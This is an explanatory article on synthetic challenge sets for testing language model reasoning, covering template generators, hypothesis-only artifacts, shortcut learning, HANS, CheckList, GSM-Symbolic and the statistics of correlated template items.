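# Synthetic challenge sets for testing language model reasoning, and how models learn the generator's labelling rule instead of the skill

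## Generated test sets, labels and shortcuts: the basic terms

A synthetic challenge set is a collection of items that a program generates to test one skill or suspected weakness of a language model (software trained on large amounts of text to continue, answer or classify text). The program also works out each item's correct answer, called its label. The set's maker doesn't have to write thousands of questions by hand or pay people to answer them, and can control exactly what changes from one item to the next.

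Ordinary benchmarks offer much less of that control. A benchmark is a standard test set, and its usual result is aggregate accuracy, the share of correct answers over all items, with no breakdown by type. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) complained in *Beyond Accuracy* that a single figure makes it hard to tell where a model fails or how to fix it. For example, in *ArgGYM*, Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues (2026) tested models on twelve kinds of problem about arguments and counter-arguments. The best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, solved 82.4% of the problems overall but only 57.5% of those about where the support for a claim breaks down, a weakness that the overall figure doesn't show.

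Linguists were building test sets of this kind, mostly by hand, long before neural networks could do much with language. The Hewlett-Packard suite of 1987 had 3,000 English items, and *Framework and Resources for Natural Language Parser Evaluation* (2007) lists it among the best known. *TSNLP* (Lehmann, Oepen and colleagues, 1996) provided about 5,000 items for each of English, French and German. *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (Belinkov and Glass, 2018) describes a lull of a couple of decades, then a revival in which researchers used test sets to examine neural models, and some made them by filling sentence patterns from word lists. The newest form is the procedural benchmark, a program that generates new items on demand. *REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) provides more than 100 such programs with automatic answer checkers.

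### How a generator makes an item

A template is a sentence or problem pattern with slots for words or numbers. One template from Ribeiro and colleagues is "I NEGATION POSITIVE-VERB the THING", and their software fills the slots from lists: "didn't" or "can't say I" for the negation, "love" or "like" for the verb, and "food", "flight" or "service" for the thing. These seven fillers make 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 sentences, such as "I can't say I love the food". All twelve express a negative opinion, so the template's writer knows the label before the program runs. The writer also controls the vocabulary exactly, but Belinkov and Glass point out that the sentences sound less natural than ones from real text.

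Reasoning problems need a more complex program because the answer depends on what fills the template's slots. The generator is the whole program, including its templates, its vocabulary, and its methods for sampling items and computing answers. In *Can Transformers Reason in Fragments of Natural Language?*, Schlegel, Pavlov and Pratt-Hartmann (2022) built a generator for problems about whether a set of sentences is consistent, meaning that they could all be true together.

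In the simplest version, the program starts each sentence by picking a form at random. Four times in five it picks a universal form ("Every … is a …" or "No … is a …"), and otherwise one that starts with "Some". It then draws two nouns from a list that includes words such as "artist" and "beekeeper", and gives each noun a 50% chance of being negated. It repeats this until the item has its planned number of sentences, between 15 and 30. An automated theorem prover, a program that searches for logical proofs, then checks the sentences for a contradiction, and its result becomes the label. The model reads the sentences in plain English.

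Suppose the program draws the sentences "Every artist is a beekeeper", "No beekeeper is a dentist" and "Some artist is a dentist". The third sentence is true only if somebody is both an artist and a dentist. That person would also be a beekeeper, because every artist is one, but no beekeeper is a dentist. The three sentences can't all be true, so the label is "inconsistent".

Schlegel and colleagues set the number of nouns at 0.8 times the number of sentences because they had found by trial that this ratio makes about half the items consistent. No single item reveals this choice. A different ratio could change the mix of labels considerably, even though the sentences would look the same and the theorem prover would be just as reliable.

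### Natural language inference, and guessing from half the question

Much of what researchers know about predictable labels comes from work on natural language inference, a task in which a system reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and chooses one of three labels. The label is entailment if the hypothesis is definitely true given the premise, contradiction if it is definitely false, and neutral if it might be true. For example, the premise "Two dogs are running through a field" entails "There are animals outdoors", contradicts "The pets are sitting on a couch", and is neutral towards "Some puppies are running to catch a stick."

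For the two large collections of such pairs, SNLI and MultiNLI, paid online workers read each premise and wrote one hypothesis of each kind. The labels therefore rest on human judgement, and some are debatable. Schlegel and colleagues remark that these datasets are full of pairs labelled as contradictions that are not logically contradictory, such as holding a dog and holding a cat. Inference questions can also be generated, as in HANS, which McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) built from templates for *Right for the Wrong Reasons*.

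Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier to predict the label from the hypothesis alone. The classifier looks only at words and pairs of neighbouring words. It got 67% of SNLI right, and 52 to 54% of MultiNLI's two test sets, even though it had no premise to infer from. Always giving the most common label would score 34 to 35%.

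The workers' habits explain this. They can quickly write a contradiction by adding "nobody" or "not", a neutral sentence by inventing a purpose, and an entailed one by swapping "dogs" for "animals". The dog example above comes from the workers' instructions, and Gururangan and colleagues suspect that it led to some of these habits. Length is also related to the label, since half the SNLI hypotheses of twelve or more words are neutral.

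Gururangan and colleagues also tested whether models of the time that saw both sentences relied on the same cues. They split each test set into the items their hypothesis-only classifier got right and those it got wrong. The best of three models scored 93.4% on the first group of SNLI items and 72.7% on the second. The 72.7% is still far above chance, so the model had learned more than word cues. Some of the items in the second group may just be harder, but the gap of about twenty points suggests that a good part of the overall score came from the cues.

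The problem remains when language models replace the workers. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), classifiers that saw only machine-written hypotheses again guessed the labels with high accuracy. Classifiers trained on one language model's output also did much better on another's than on SNLI, so different models may produce similar cues. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) still lists the old cues "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" as the top signs of contradiction in SNLI.

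A shallow baseline is a classifier that gets only part of the input or a few surface features. Its score measures how well that information predicts the labels.

### Shortcuts, and two kinds of test

A shortcut is a cue, such as the word "not" in a hypothesis, that lets a model predict the label on a given set without the intended skill. The intended skill is the reasoning the set is meant to test, and it gives the right answer on every valid item, whoever made it. A shortcut works only as long as the items keep the same pattern between cue and label.

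*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives a toy example of a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but fell to random guessing once position no longer went with shape, because it had learned where the objects were instead of what they looked like. Counting white pixels would also have worked on the original pictures, since the moons were smaller. Geirhos and colleagues argue that if the test pictures come from the same process as the training pictures, no score can distinguish a model that uses shape from one that uses position or size.

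The same holds for text. Suppose a researcher fine-tunes a model on a generator's output, which means training an already trained model further on that data. The obvious check is a same-generator test, which uses new items from the generator that made the training items. A transfer test checks the same skill with different templates, different sampling choices or a different generator. Only the transfer test can reveal a shortcut that works on everything the original generator makes. However, it must test only the same skill, because a lower score on items that also require something new would be weak evidence of a shortcut.

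### A correct label can still be a predictable one

Generated sets can have the same problem, even though no tired worker writes the hypotheses and a solver computes the answers. The solver ensures only that each label is correct. Someone may still be able to guess the labels without solving anything, depending on which items the program tends to produce across the whole set. Gururangan and colleagues had already made this point about human-written data, where the cues do not make any single example wrong and the fault lies in the distribution of the samples.

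Suppose a poorly designed version of the consistency generator produces items of two lengths, half with 5 sentences and half with 20. More sentences create more chances for a contradiction, so suppose also that 20% of the short items and 80% of the long ones are inconsistent. The theorem prover labels every item correctly, and the labels are balanced overall, because 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.5. Yet a model that only counts sentences, and answers "inconsistent" whenever there are 20, is right 80% of the time, even on fresh items from the same generator. If the programmer changes the sampling so that half the items of each length are inconsistent, the accuracy of counting drops to 50%, while a model that checks for contradictions gets 100% on both versions.

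Let *y* be the label of an item *x*, and let *f*(*x*) be a summary of the item that is easy to compute, such as its number of sentences. The labels are predictable from *f* whenever P(*y* | *f*(*x*)) differs from P(*y*), whether or not the labels are correct. A summary that is correlated with the label in this way is a statistical feature.

Real generators also produce shortcuts. *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) presents SimpleLogic, a set of small deduction puzzles. An algorithm derives every label by valid steps, but the number of rules in a puzzle still helps to predict its label. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, 2026) reports a stronger shortcut in CLadder, a popular generator of questions about cause and effect. Many CLadder items describe a network of causes, state some probabilities, and ask whether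 an action would increase or decrease the chance of an outcome. A model can nearly always answer these items correctly without reading the network, by comparing the first two probabilities and noting whether the question says "increase" or "decrease".

The labelling rule is how a generator pairs inputs with labels in practice, including the effects of its sampling choices. The central problem with synthetic challenge sets is that a model can learn this rule instead of the intended skill, and it can score high on test items from the same generator either way. Auditing the answer key doesn't show which one the model has learned, because every label may be correct in both cases.

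### One generator, three uses

People use generators to test models, diagnose their failures and train them. Testing means running the model on the items without further training. To diagnose a failure, Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, fine-tune the model on a small number of items from the challenge set it failed and check whether the failure disappears. Training uses far more items and now often takes the form of reinforcement learning, where a program checks each of the model's answers and rewards the correct ones. The same code can serve several purposes. For example, *Reasoning Core* (Lacombe, Quesnel and Sileo, 2026) offers one suite for early training, reinforcement learning and testing finished models.

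This is convenient, but a generator used to train a model is a poor way to test it afterwards, because the test items follow the same labelling rule as the training items. The usual defence is that the test items are new. Stojanovski and colleagues, for example, write that their library removes worries about memorisation because no two of its items are identical. New items do stop a model from succeeding by recalling particular questions and answers, but it can still succeed by using the labelling rule if it learned that rule in training.

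*Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes test-data contamination, where the test items appear in the training data, from task contamination, where the model has trained on other examples of the same task. It compares a model that has seen three school mathematics problems of some type with one that has seen 10,000. The first model may still need to reason through a fourth problem, while the second may solve its next one by filling in a familiar pattern. Procedural generation protects well against test-data contamination, but training on the generator's output is task contamination by design.

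Deveci and colleagues found that training on generated items raised a model's score on similar items far more than its scores on outside benchmarks. They trained a small model on new items from the same generators as a fixed, held-out test set, and its success rate on that set rose from 20.4% to 53.3%. On thirteen outside benchmarks, the changes ranged from a loss of 0.8 points to a gain of 5.4. This does not prove that the model learned a labelling rule, since the outside benchmarks partly test other things and the model already scored above 90% on several of them. But it does mean that the 32.9-point gain does not measure how much the model improved at reasoning in general.

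Making the test less like the training tasks only partly helps. *GDPevo* (2026), a benchmark for software agents that are supposed to improve with practice, faced two problems. If the training tasks demonstrate the test procedure, the agent may improve only by reusing a template. But a lack of improvement is also uninformative if the training tasks are unrelated to the test, because the agent had nothing useful to learn. *GDPevo* therefore specifies in advance what knowledge should carry over to each test task and what will change.

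## Writing templates that expose a failure the average score hides

The clearest worked example of a synthetic challenge set is still HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems, where NLI is natural language inference), which McCoy and colleagues published in 2019. The models that failed it then are long out of date, as are their scores, but the procedure is still useful. McCoy and colleagues guessed at a shortcut that models might be using, then looked for sentence pairs on which the shortcut and the intended skill give different labels. They wrote templates for those pairs and for similar pairs on which the two agree, and reported scores for the two groups separately.

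### Naming a rival heuristic

McCoy and colleagues call such a shortcut a heuristic. They suspected that inference models used three heuristics, each of which predicts "entailment" from the form of the two sentences rather than their meaning.

| Heuristic | Answer "entailment" if the hypothesis… | A case where this is right | A case where this is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | uses only words from the premise | "The lawyer was advised by the actor" → "The actor advised the lawyer" | "The doctors visited the lawyer" → "The lawyer visited the doctors" |
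| Subsequence | is an unbroken run of words from the premise | "Angry tourists helped the lawyer" → "Tourists helped the lawyer" | "The senator near the lawyer danced" → "The lawyer danced" |
| Constituent | is a complete grammatical unit of the premise | "Before the actor slept, the senator ran" → "The actor slept" | "If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist" → "The actor slept" |

Each heuristic in the table is a special case of the one above it. For example, "The lawyer danced" appears as consecutive words in its premise but is not a grammatical unit there, because it was the senator who danced.

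The training data gave reason to suspect that models might learn these heuristics. Among the 392,702 training pairs in MultiNLI, McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 that support the overlap heuristic and only 261 that contradict it. They counted 1,274 supporting and 72 contradicting pairs for the subsequence heuristic, and 1,004 and 58 for the constituent heuristic.

Counts like these can only suggest that a model uses a heuristic. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, point out that a cue such as "never" can correlate with the contradiction label in MultiNLI without a given model relying on it. They automated the search for such patterns by having a language model propose them as short pieces of code, then using statistical tests to keep the ones that correlate with a label. Another language model then edits a pattern out of a sentence pair without changing how the two sentences relate.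 If the classifier's prediction shifts, the classifier was using the pattern.

Their program found the overlap heuristic without human hints. It confirmed nine of ten candidate patterns for BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, but only six for RoBERTa, a later model of the same kind. Both models had learned the task from MultiNLI, so the training data alone did not determine which cues a model would use.

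### The arithmetic of a hidden failure

A benchmark mixes many types of item. If type *k* makes up a share *p*ₖ of the items, and a model gets a fraction *a*ₖ of that type right, then its aggregate accuracy is

*A* = *p*₁*a*₁ + *p*₂*a*₂ + … + *p*ₙ*a*ₙ

A complete failure on one type therefore lowers *A* by no more than that type's share.

A model that always follows the overlap heuristic where it applies, and makes no other mistakes, would get 261 of MultiNLI's 392,702 training pairs wrong, which lowers its accuracy by about 0.07 percentage points. If the usual evaluation set of 9,815 pairs has the same mix, the heuristic would cause six or seven errors there. The sampling error of an 84% score on that set is about 0.4 points, more than five times that drop in accuracy.

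Only the 261 pairs in the training data on which the heuristic and the skill disagree can distinguish the two. Scoring all 2,419 pairs to which the heuristic applies wouldn't help much, because the heuristic gets the other 2,158 right, which gives it a respectable-looking score of 89%.

With so few exceptions, a model gains almost nothing in training by learning them, which may be why it picks up the heuristic. McCoy and colleagues found that 133 of the 261 exceptions have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, like "I don't care" and "I care". A model can get those right with a second shortcut based on negation, which leaves 128 pairs, or 0.03% of the training set, from which it could learn that word order matters.

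### Templates on both sides, and the controls

HANS raises the share of items on which a heuristic gives the wrong label from a fraction of a percent to one half. For each of three heuristics, McCoy and colleagues wrote five templates on which it gives the right label and five on which it gives the wrong one, then generated 1,000 items from each template, for a total of 30,000. One template that contradicts the subsequence heuristic pairs the premise "The [noun 1] [preposition] the [noun 2] [verb]" with the hypothesis "The [noun 2] [verb]", as in "The lawyer by the actor ran" and "The actor ran".

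The test set needs items on which the heuristic is right, even though a model with the skill and a model with the heuristic both get them right. Without them, a model that answered "non-entailment" to everything would score 100%. With them, a model that always says "entailment", a model that never does and a model that flips a coin all score 50% overall, but their scores differ by label. The first scores 100% on entailment items and 0% on non-entailment items, the second does the reverse, and the third scores 50% on both.

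Templates should also leave as few other explanations as possible for a model's answer. "The student read the book" does not entail "The book read the student", but a model could get that pair right using only the fact that books don't read. McCoy and colleagues therefore chose nouns and verbs that still make sense when the subject and object are swapped, such as doctors visiting lawyers.

They also worried that a model might fail because it hadn't seen a verb used in a particular way. "The doctor believed the lawyer saw the officer" does not entail "The doctor believed the lawyer", but a model might get this wrong if "believed" had only a simple object in its training data. So they used only verbs that appear at least 50 times in MultiNLI's training set in every construction the templates needed. They made sure that no item testing the lexical overlap heuristic also fell under the subsequence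 or constituent heuristic.

HANS merges the "neutral" and "contradiction" labels into "non-entailment", because readers can disagree about which of the two applies. Given "The judge helped the actor", the sentence "The actor helped the judge" is strictly neutral, since the actor may have helped as well, but many readers would take the first sentence to rule out the second. If a three-label model answers either "neutral" or "contradiction", HANS counts the answer as "non-entailment".

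### What the 2019 models did

McCoy and colleagues tested four models trained on MultiNLI. Decomposable Attention ignores word order, ESIM reads the words in sequence, SPINN receives the sentence's grammatical structure as part of its input, and BERT was first trained on a huge amount of ordinary text. The table shows the percentage each model got correct on MultiNLI and in each of the six cells of HANS.

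| Model | MultiNLI | Entailment: overlap | Entailment: subsequence | Entailment: constituent | Non-entailment: overlap | Non-entailment: subsequence | Non-entailment: constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention | 72 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| ESIM | 77 | 98 | 100 | 99 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| SPINN | 67 | 96 | 96 | 93 | 2 | 6 | 11 |
| BERT | 84 | 95 | 99 | 98 | 16 | 4 | 16 |

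BERT was nearly always right on one half of HANS and nearly always wrong on the other. Its six cells average 55%, so anyone who saw only that figure would think BERT was more or less guessing, and would miss the failure HANS was built to expose.

Accuracy also varies within cells. BERT's 16% for overlap includes 39% on conjunctions, where "The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists" does not entail "The presidents saw the tourists", and 0% on plain swaps of subject and object. BERT scored 100% on passive premises that entail the hypothesis and 0% on those that don't, so its perfect score isn't evidence that it could read a passive sentence.

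To check whether the items were simply too hard, McCoy and colleagues gave a sample to people. Three linguists got 97% right, while paid online workers got only 76%, even after the exclusion of 105 of the 200 participants for failing easy control questions. Some HANS sentences do mislead human readers. But unlike the models, the workers scored about the same on entailments (75%) and non-entailments (77%), so the heuristics probably didn't cause the workers' mistakes.

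The results fit the heuristics very well, but they don't show whether the model or its training data caused the failure. McCoy and colleagues mostly blame the data, partly because earlier work suggested that BERT could tell subjects from objects and partly because adding HANS-like items to its training removed the failure. The model's structure also mattered somewhat, since SPINN had the worst MultiNLI score of the four models but did better than ESIM and Decomposable Attention on the non-entailed constituent items.

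### The same model, trained again

BERT's 0% on subject-object swaps came from a single training run. Training involves random choices set by a number called the seed, so another seed gives a slightly different model. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT on MultiNLI 100 times from the same pretrained weights, varying only the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the small classifier on top of BERT.

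The 100 models all scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MultiNLI, but their scores on subject-object swaps ranged from 0% to 66%, with a mean of 19%. The range was even wider, from 4% to 76%, on pairs such as "The judge behind the manager saw the doctors" and "The doctors saw the manager". Across all the non-entailed overlap items, the worst model scored 5% and the best 55%.

The well-known 0% was therefore at the bottom of the range, and a different seed could have produced a much less extreme result. The main conclusion still holds, because even the best of the 100 runs scored barely above chance on the non-entailed overlap items. Accuracy in the other two non-entailed categories was also low across all runs, at 1 to 14% for subsequence and 3 to 24% for constituent.

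This variation makes it risky to compare two models on one run each. The standard deviation on subject-object swaps was 17 points, so the difference between two single runs of the *same* method has a standard deviation of about 17 × √2 = 24 points. A 20-point improvement on swaps in one run of a new training method is therefore weak evidence that the method helps. Averaging ten runs reduces the standard error of each mean to about 5 points.

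McCoy, Min and Linzen suspect that training can end at many different sets of weights that fit the MultiNLI data equally well, and that chance determines which one a run reaches. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later evidence for something like this. The runs that did fairly well on the overlap items and the runs that failed were in separate basins, which are regions of low training error separated by higher error.

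In *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, Min, Yang and Wein (2025) trained BERT ten more times and reproduced the failure. Their models averaged 84% on MultiNLI but 52% on HANS, where they answered "entailment" on 94.7% of items, although that answer is correct for only half.

### Larger models on HANS

Large language models usually answer HANS items from a prompt without fine-tuning, often with a few solved examples, and they do much better than BERT did. Honda and Oka (2025), in *Exploring Explanations Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning*, put eight solved examples from SNLI in the prompt. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 88% on HANS, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro 87%, and Gemini 2.0 Flash 73%. Prompts that gave reasons for every possible label before the answer raised Gemini 2.0 Flash to 85% but hardly changed GPT-4o's score. The best models of late 2026 are well ahead of these and would probably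 score higher.

Model size still affects performance. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) reports 52% for Gemma 3 1B, a very small Google model. Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues found in *Lost in Inference* (2024) that larger Llama and Mistral models beat smaller ones on HANS, and that all of them needed at least one example in the prompt to do reasonably well. They also checked the training data of two of their own models for test-data contamination and found almost no HANS text.

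Overall scores are less informative than the 2019 tables, however. GPT-4o's 88% could mean 88% on both labels, or 100% on entailments and 76% on non-entailments. Mueller, Webson and colleagues (2023) did split their scores by label in *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly*, and GPT-4 got 97% of entailments and 64% of non-entailments. Google's Flan-PaLM and an early version of GPT-3 had nearly the same average, 69.5% and 69%, but Flan-PaLM got 100% of entailments and 39% of non-entailments, while GPT-3 got 56% and 82%. When GPT-3 was also prompted to write out its reasoning, it got 99% and 2%, close to what a model following the heuristics would score.

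A rising average can also mislead. Min and colleagues gave GPT-4o a graph of each sentence's meaning along with the sentence, which raised its HANS score from 82% to 87% but cut its MultiNLI score from 91% to 75%. The graphs exaggerated small differences in wording, so GPT-4o answered "no" more often. This raises scores on HANS because models' errors there tend to be false entailments.

Fine-tuning on MultiNLI can still produce something like the old pattern in newer models. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) reports that a Llama and a Qwen model fine-tuned on a small part of MultiNLI got only 39.2% and 45.1% of HANS's non-entailment items right. A training method meant to discourage such heuristics raised these scores to 47.5% and 50.3%, still about chance.

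HANS's design also works for other heuristics. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) tested 14 models on short logical arguments, where the heuristic is to call an argument valid if its conclusion is believable. For example, "All birds can fly, penguins are birds, so penguins can fly" is valid, but its conclusion is false. The study scored every answer twice, once against validity and once against believability. Six models matched validity more than 95% of the time. Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, matched believability 14.5 points more often than it matched validity.

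### CheckList: from one suspicion to a grid of tests

HANS only tests for heuristics that somebody has already thought of. CheckList, the method that Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2020, starts from a list of things a model ought to be able to do, such as handling negation, and crosses it with three types of test. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) explains the types by analogy with software testing:

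- A minimum functionality test is a batch of simple items with known answers, like a programmer's test of one small piece of code.
- An invariance test changes something that shouldn't matter, such as a person's name, and checks that the prediction stays the same. Some generated variants of mathematics problems use the same idea.
- A directional expectation test makes a change that should move the prediction a particular way. Adding a complaint to a restaurant review should not make it look more positive.

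The last two types don't need an answer key, because they compare a model's predictions before and after a change. But a model that gives the same wrong answer both times passes an invariance test.

The grid seems to help people find faults. In one of Ribeiro and colleagues' user studies, practitioners with CheckList wrote twice as many tests and found almost three times as many bugs as those without it. In another, the team responsible for a commercial sentiment model found new bugs in it, though they had already tested it extensively.

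Tarunesh, Aditya and Choudhury (2021), in *Trusting RoBERTa over BERT*, applied the method to inference, using 194 templates to generate about 184,000 items covering 17 capabilities. BERT scored 84.5% on MultiNLI but 59.4% on the templated items, and RoBERTa scored 90.2% and 68.2%. The breakdown by capability is more useful than either average. BERT got 96% on syntax but 31% on numbers, where one task was to infer that a man has five children from a complete list of their names. RoBERTa was better than BERT on most capabilities but worse on spatial reasoning, at 36% against 53%.

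The averages also depend on how many templates each capability happened to have, which was 27 for "and" and "or" but only two for conditionals. The 100 BERT runs are a reason not to read much into small gaps between the two models, since each was a single published version.

A low score on a capability shows where a model fails but not why, and sometimes the label is part of the problem. BERT scored lowest, at 30%, on implicature, which is what a speaker suggests without strictly saying it. One implicature template treats "Helen hired some of the teachers" as entailing that she didn't hire all of them. That is a fair conclusion in conversation, but it doesn't follow in strict logic, since someone who hired all the teachers also hired some. A model that answers "neutral" may be following the stricter convention rather than failing to reason.

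Tarunesh and colleagues also found that models were inconsistent within a single template, getting some items right and others wrong even though the sentence pattern and correct label stayed the same and only the fillers changed. Template writers should therefore record which words fill each slot, so that they can break the scores down by filler as well as by template.

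## What a drop on generated variants does and does not show

The other main way to build a synthetic challenge set starts from problems that models already solve. The maker turns each problem into a template, and a program fills the slots with new names, numbers or symbols, or inserts a clause that shouldn't affect the answer. A model that solved the original by reasoning should solve the variants about as often, while one that had memorised the original, or matched it to something similar in its training data, should do worse.

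Testing with generated variants is easier than building a set like HANS because it doesn't require a guess about which shortcut models are using, but a drop in score then doesn't show what caused it. The drop is evidence of a missing skill only if the variants are as hard as the originals in every other way, and in the best-known sets they often aren't.

### GSM-Symbolic

GSM8K is a collection of more than 8,000 grade-school word problems that need only the four basic arithmetic operations. By 2024 the best models got about 95% of its test questions right, but the questions had been public for years, so models could have seen them in training. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 of the test questions into templates and generated 50 versions of each.

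One template is based on a problem about a child's toys. The child has 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings, and a new tube of bouncy balls brings the total to 62, so the tube holds 62 − 31 − 8 − 9 = 14 balls. The template replaces every number with a variable that has a range, and sets conditions that keep the question and answer consistent. Mirzadeh and colleagues checked ten samples from each template by hand, and rechecked any question that fewer than two models answered correctly.

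They also made harder versions with one or two extra clauses that change the calculation, and a version called GSM-NoOp, which adds a clause that doesn't affect the answer. In one NoOp item, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are a bit smaller than average. He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis. Two of the models subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

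The table shows the percentage correct for four of the 25 models. Phi-3-mini and Gemma 2 9B are small models from Microsoft and Google, and o1-preview was OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length before answering.

| Model | 100 originals | New names and numbers | One extra clause | Two extra clauses | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 63.4 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
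| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0 | 79.1 | 68.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 93.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 95.4 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the language models of the time weren't capable of genuine logical reasoning and instead tried to copy reasoning steps from their training data. The second column of scores is the best test of that idea, because only names and numbers change. GPT-4o lost 0.1 points there, which even then counted against a claim about language models in general. The extra clauses make a problem longer and harder, so lower scores on those versions are to be expected. The irrelevant clauses caused by far the largest drops.

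### How many models really got worse?

Phi-3.5-mini, another small Microsoft model, scored 88.0% on the originals and an average of 82.1% on the variants. To test whether such drops were real, Mirzadeh and colleagues treated the variants as 50 separate tests of 100 questions each and compared the 50 scores with the score on the originals. Phi-3.5-mini's 50 scores have a standard deviation of 3.4 points, so their mean has a standard error of 3.4/√50, or about 0.5. The drop of 5.9 points is about 12 standard errors, which looks like overwhelming evidence of a real drop.

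The 88% comes from only 100 questions, so it has a standard error of √(0.88 × 0.12/100), or 3.2 points, which that calculation leaves out. Including this error makes the drop a little under two standard errors.

In *Towards More Rigorous Evaluations of Language Models*, Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025) redid the comparison for all 25 models, treating both scores as uncertain. Three models did significantly worse on the variants, one did significantly better, and the other 21 showed no significant difference. The researchers did find weak evidence of a general decline when they pooled sets of seven models from different families. Mirzadeh and colleagues replied in a later version of their paper that extensive testing would add little to its main point, but accepted that their results would not be significant under these assumptions.

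The same critics also objected that chance could explain the spread in Gemma 2 9B's scores. Its best and worst scores on the 50 tests were more than 12 points apart, which Mirzadeh and colleagues found striking because only names and numbers differed. But if a model gets each question right with probability 0.79, its score on 100 independent questions has a standard deviation of about 4 points, and the best and worst of 50 such scores would typically be about 18 points apart. The observed spread was, if anything, smaller than chance would produce, probably because all 50 tests use the same 100 templates.

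Some of the published scores may also be wrong. Gemma 7B and its instruction-tuned version scored 50% and 33% on the originals, but the results table lists the same mean (25.6) and standard deviation (3.25) for both on the variants. The two versions of Llama 3 8B also share a mean and standard deviation. A copying error seems more likely than a coincidence, and it matters because these pairs include two of the four models for which Ivanova and colleagues found a significant difference.

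Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, avoided that problem by running 20 of the open models again. They also used the fact that each variant belongs to a particular original, which the earlier critics couldn't do without item-level results. In their statistical model, the log-odds of a correct answer are

log[P/(1 − P)] = *a* + *b* × (1 for a variant, 0 for an original) + *u*ₜ

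where *u*ₜ is the difficulty of template *t* and *b* is the effect of being a variant. They found a significant effect for 8 of the 20 models, including Phi-3.5-mini. With 20 tests at the usual 5% threshold, about one would come out significant by chance. So the drop was probably real for some small models of 2023 and 2024, but it was never a general finding. All 20 have fewer than 30 billion parameters and none is recent.

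### Thirty thousand items that are worth sixty

Items from one template resemble each other, so a researcher learns less from them than from the same number of unrelated items. Suppose a set has *k* templates with *m* items each, and let *r* be the correlation between a model's results on two items from the same template. If *r* is 0, the set is as informative as *km* unrelated items. If *r* is 1, the model gets all versions of a template right or all of them wrong, so the set is only as informative as *k* unrelated items.

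Let each result, scored 1 or 0, have variance σ². The sum of the *m* results from one template has variance *m*σ² + *m*(*m* − 1)*r*σ², because there are *m*(*m* − 1) ordered pairs of different items and each pair has covariance *r*σ². Dividing by *m*² gives the variance of the template's average, and dividing again by *k* gives the variance of the overall accuracy:

Var(accuracy) = σ²/(*km*) × [1 + (*m* − 1)*r*]

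Independent items would give σ²/(*km*). The set is therefore worth only as many independent items as

effective number = *km* / [1 + (*m* − 1)*r*]

HANS has 30 templates with 1,000 items each. If *r* is 0.5, the divisor is 1 + 999 × 0.5 = 500.5, and the 30,000 items carry about as much information as 60 independent ones. For a model that scores 80%, the standard error is then 5.2 points, compared with 0.2 points if all 30,000 items were independent. With the same *r*, GSM-Symbolic's 5,000 items carry about as much information as 196 independent ones.

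Generating more items from the same templates hardly helps, since the effective number of items can never exceed *k*/*r*, which is 60 here. Writing more templates raises that limit. With 300 templates of 100 items each, the total is still 30,000, but the effective number rises to 594.

The correlation depends on both the model and the set. If the model's true accuracy on template *t* is *p*ₜ and its overall accuracy is *p*, then *r* is the variance of the *p*ₜ divided by *p*(1 − *p*). BERT was nearly always right on some HANS templates and nearly always wrong on others, so *r* would be close to 1 and the effective number close to 30.

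In practice nobody needs to estimate *r* separately. Długosz and colleagues resampled the templates at random 2,000 times, keeping each template's items together, and looked at how much the result varied. The calculation matters most when generalising to other templates of the same kind. Thousands of items already measure accuracy on those 30 templates very precisely. A comparison of two models on the same templates is also usually more precise than either score alone, because some of the templates' difficulty cancels out.

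### Larger numbers

Even a statistically significant drop may have a mundane cause. Ivanova and colleagues noticed that the template about toys could never produce the original question. The template's total ranges from 100 to 500 and its answer from 85 to 200, but the original total was 62 and the original answer was 14. The variants therefore require harder arithmetic.

To see how much this could matter, they measured how often two small models got plain additions right as the numbers grew, then estimated the chance of getting all three sums in the toy problem right. For Phi-3.5-mini, the estimate was 82.1% with the template's ranges and 86.6% with ranges close to the original numbers. This 4.5-point difference is most of the 5.9 points the model lost overall. For Llama 3 8B, the difference was only 0.8 points. However, this is one template out of 100, and accuracy on plain additions may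 differ from accuracy on sums inside a word problem.

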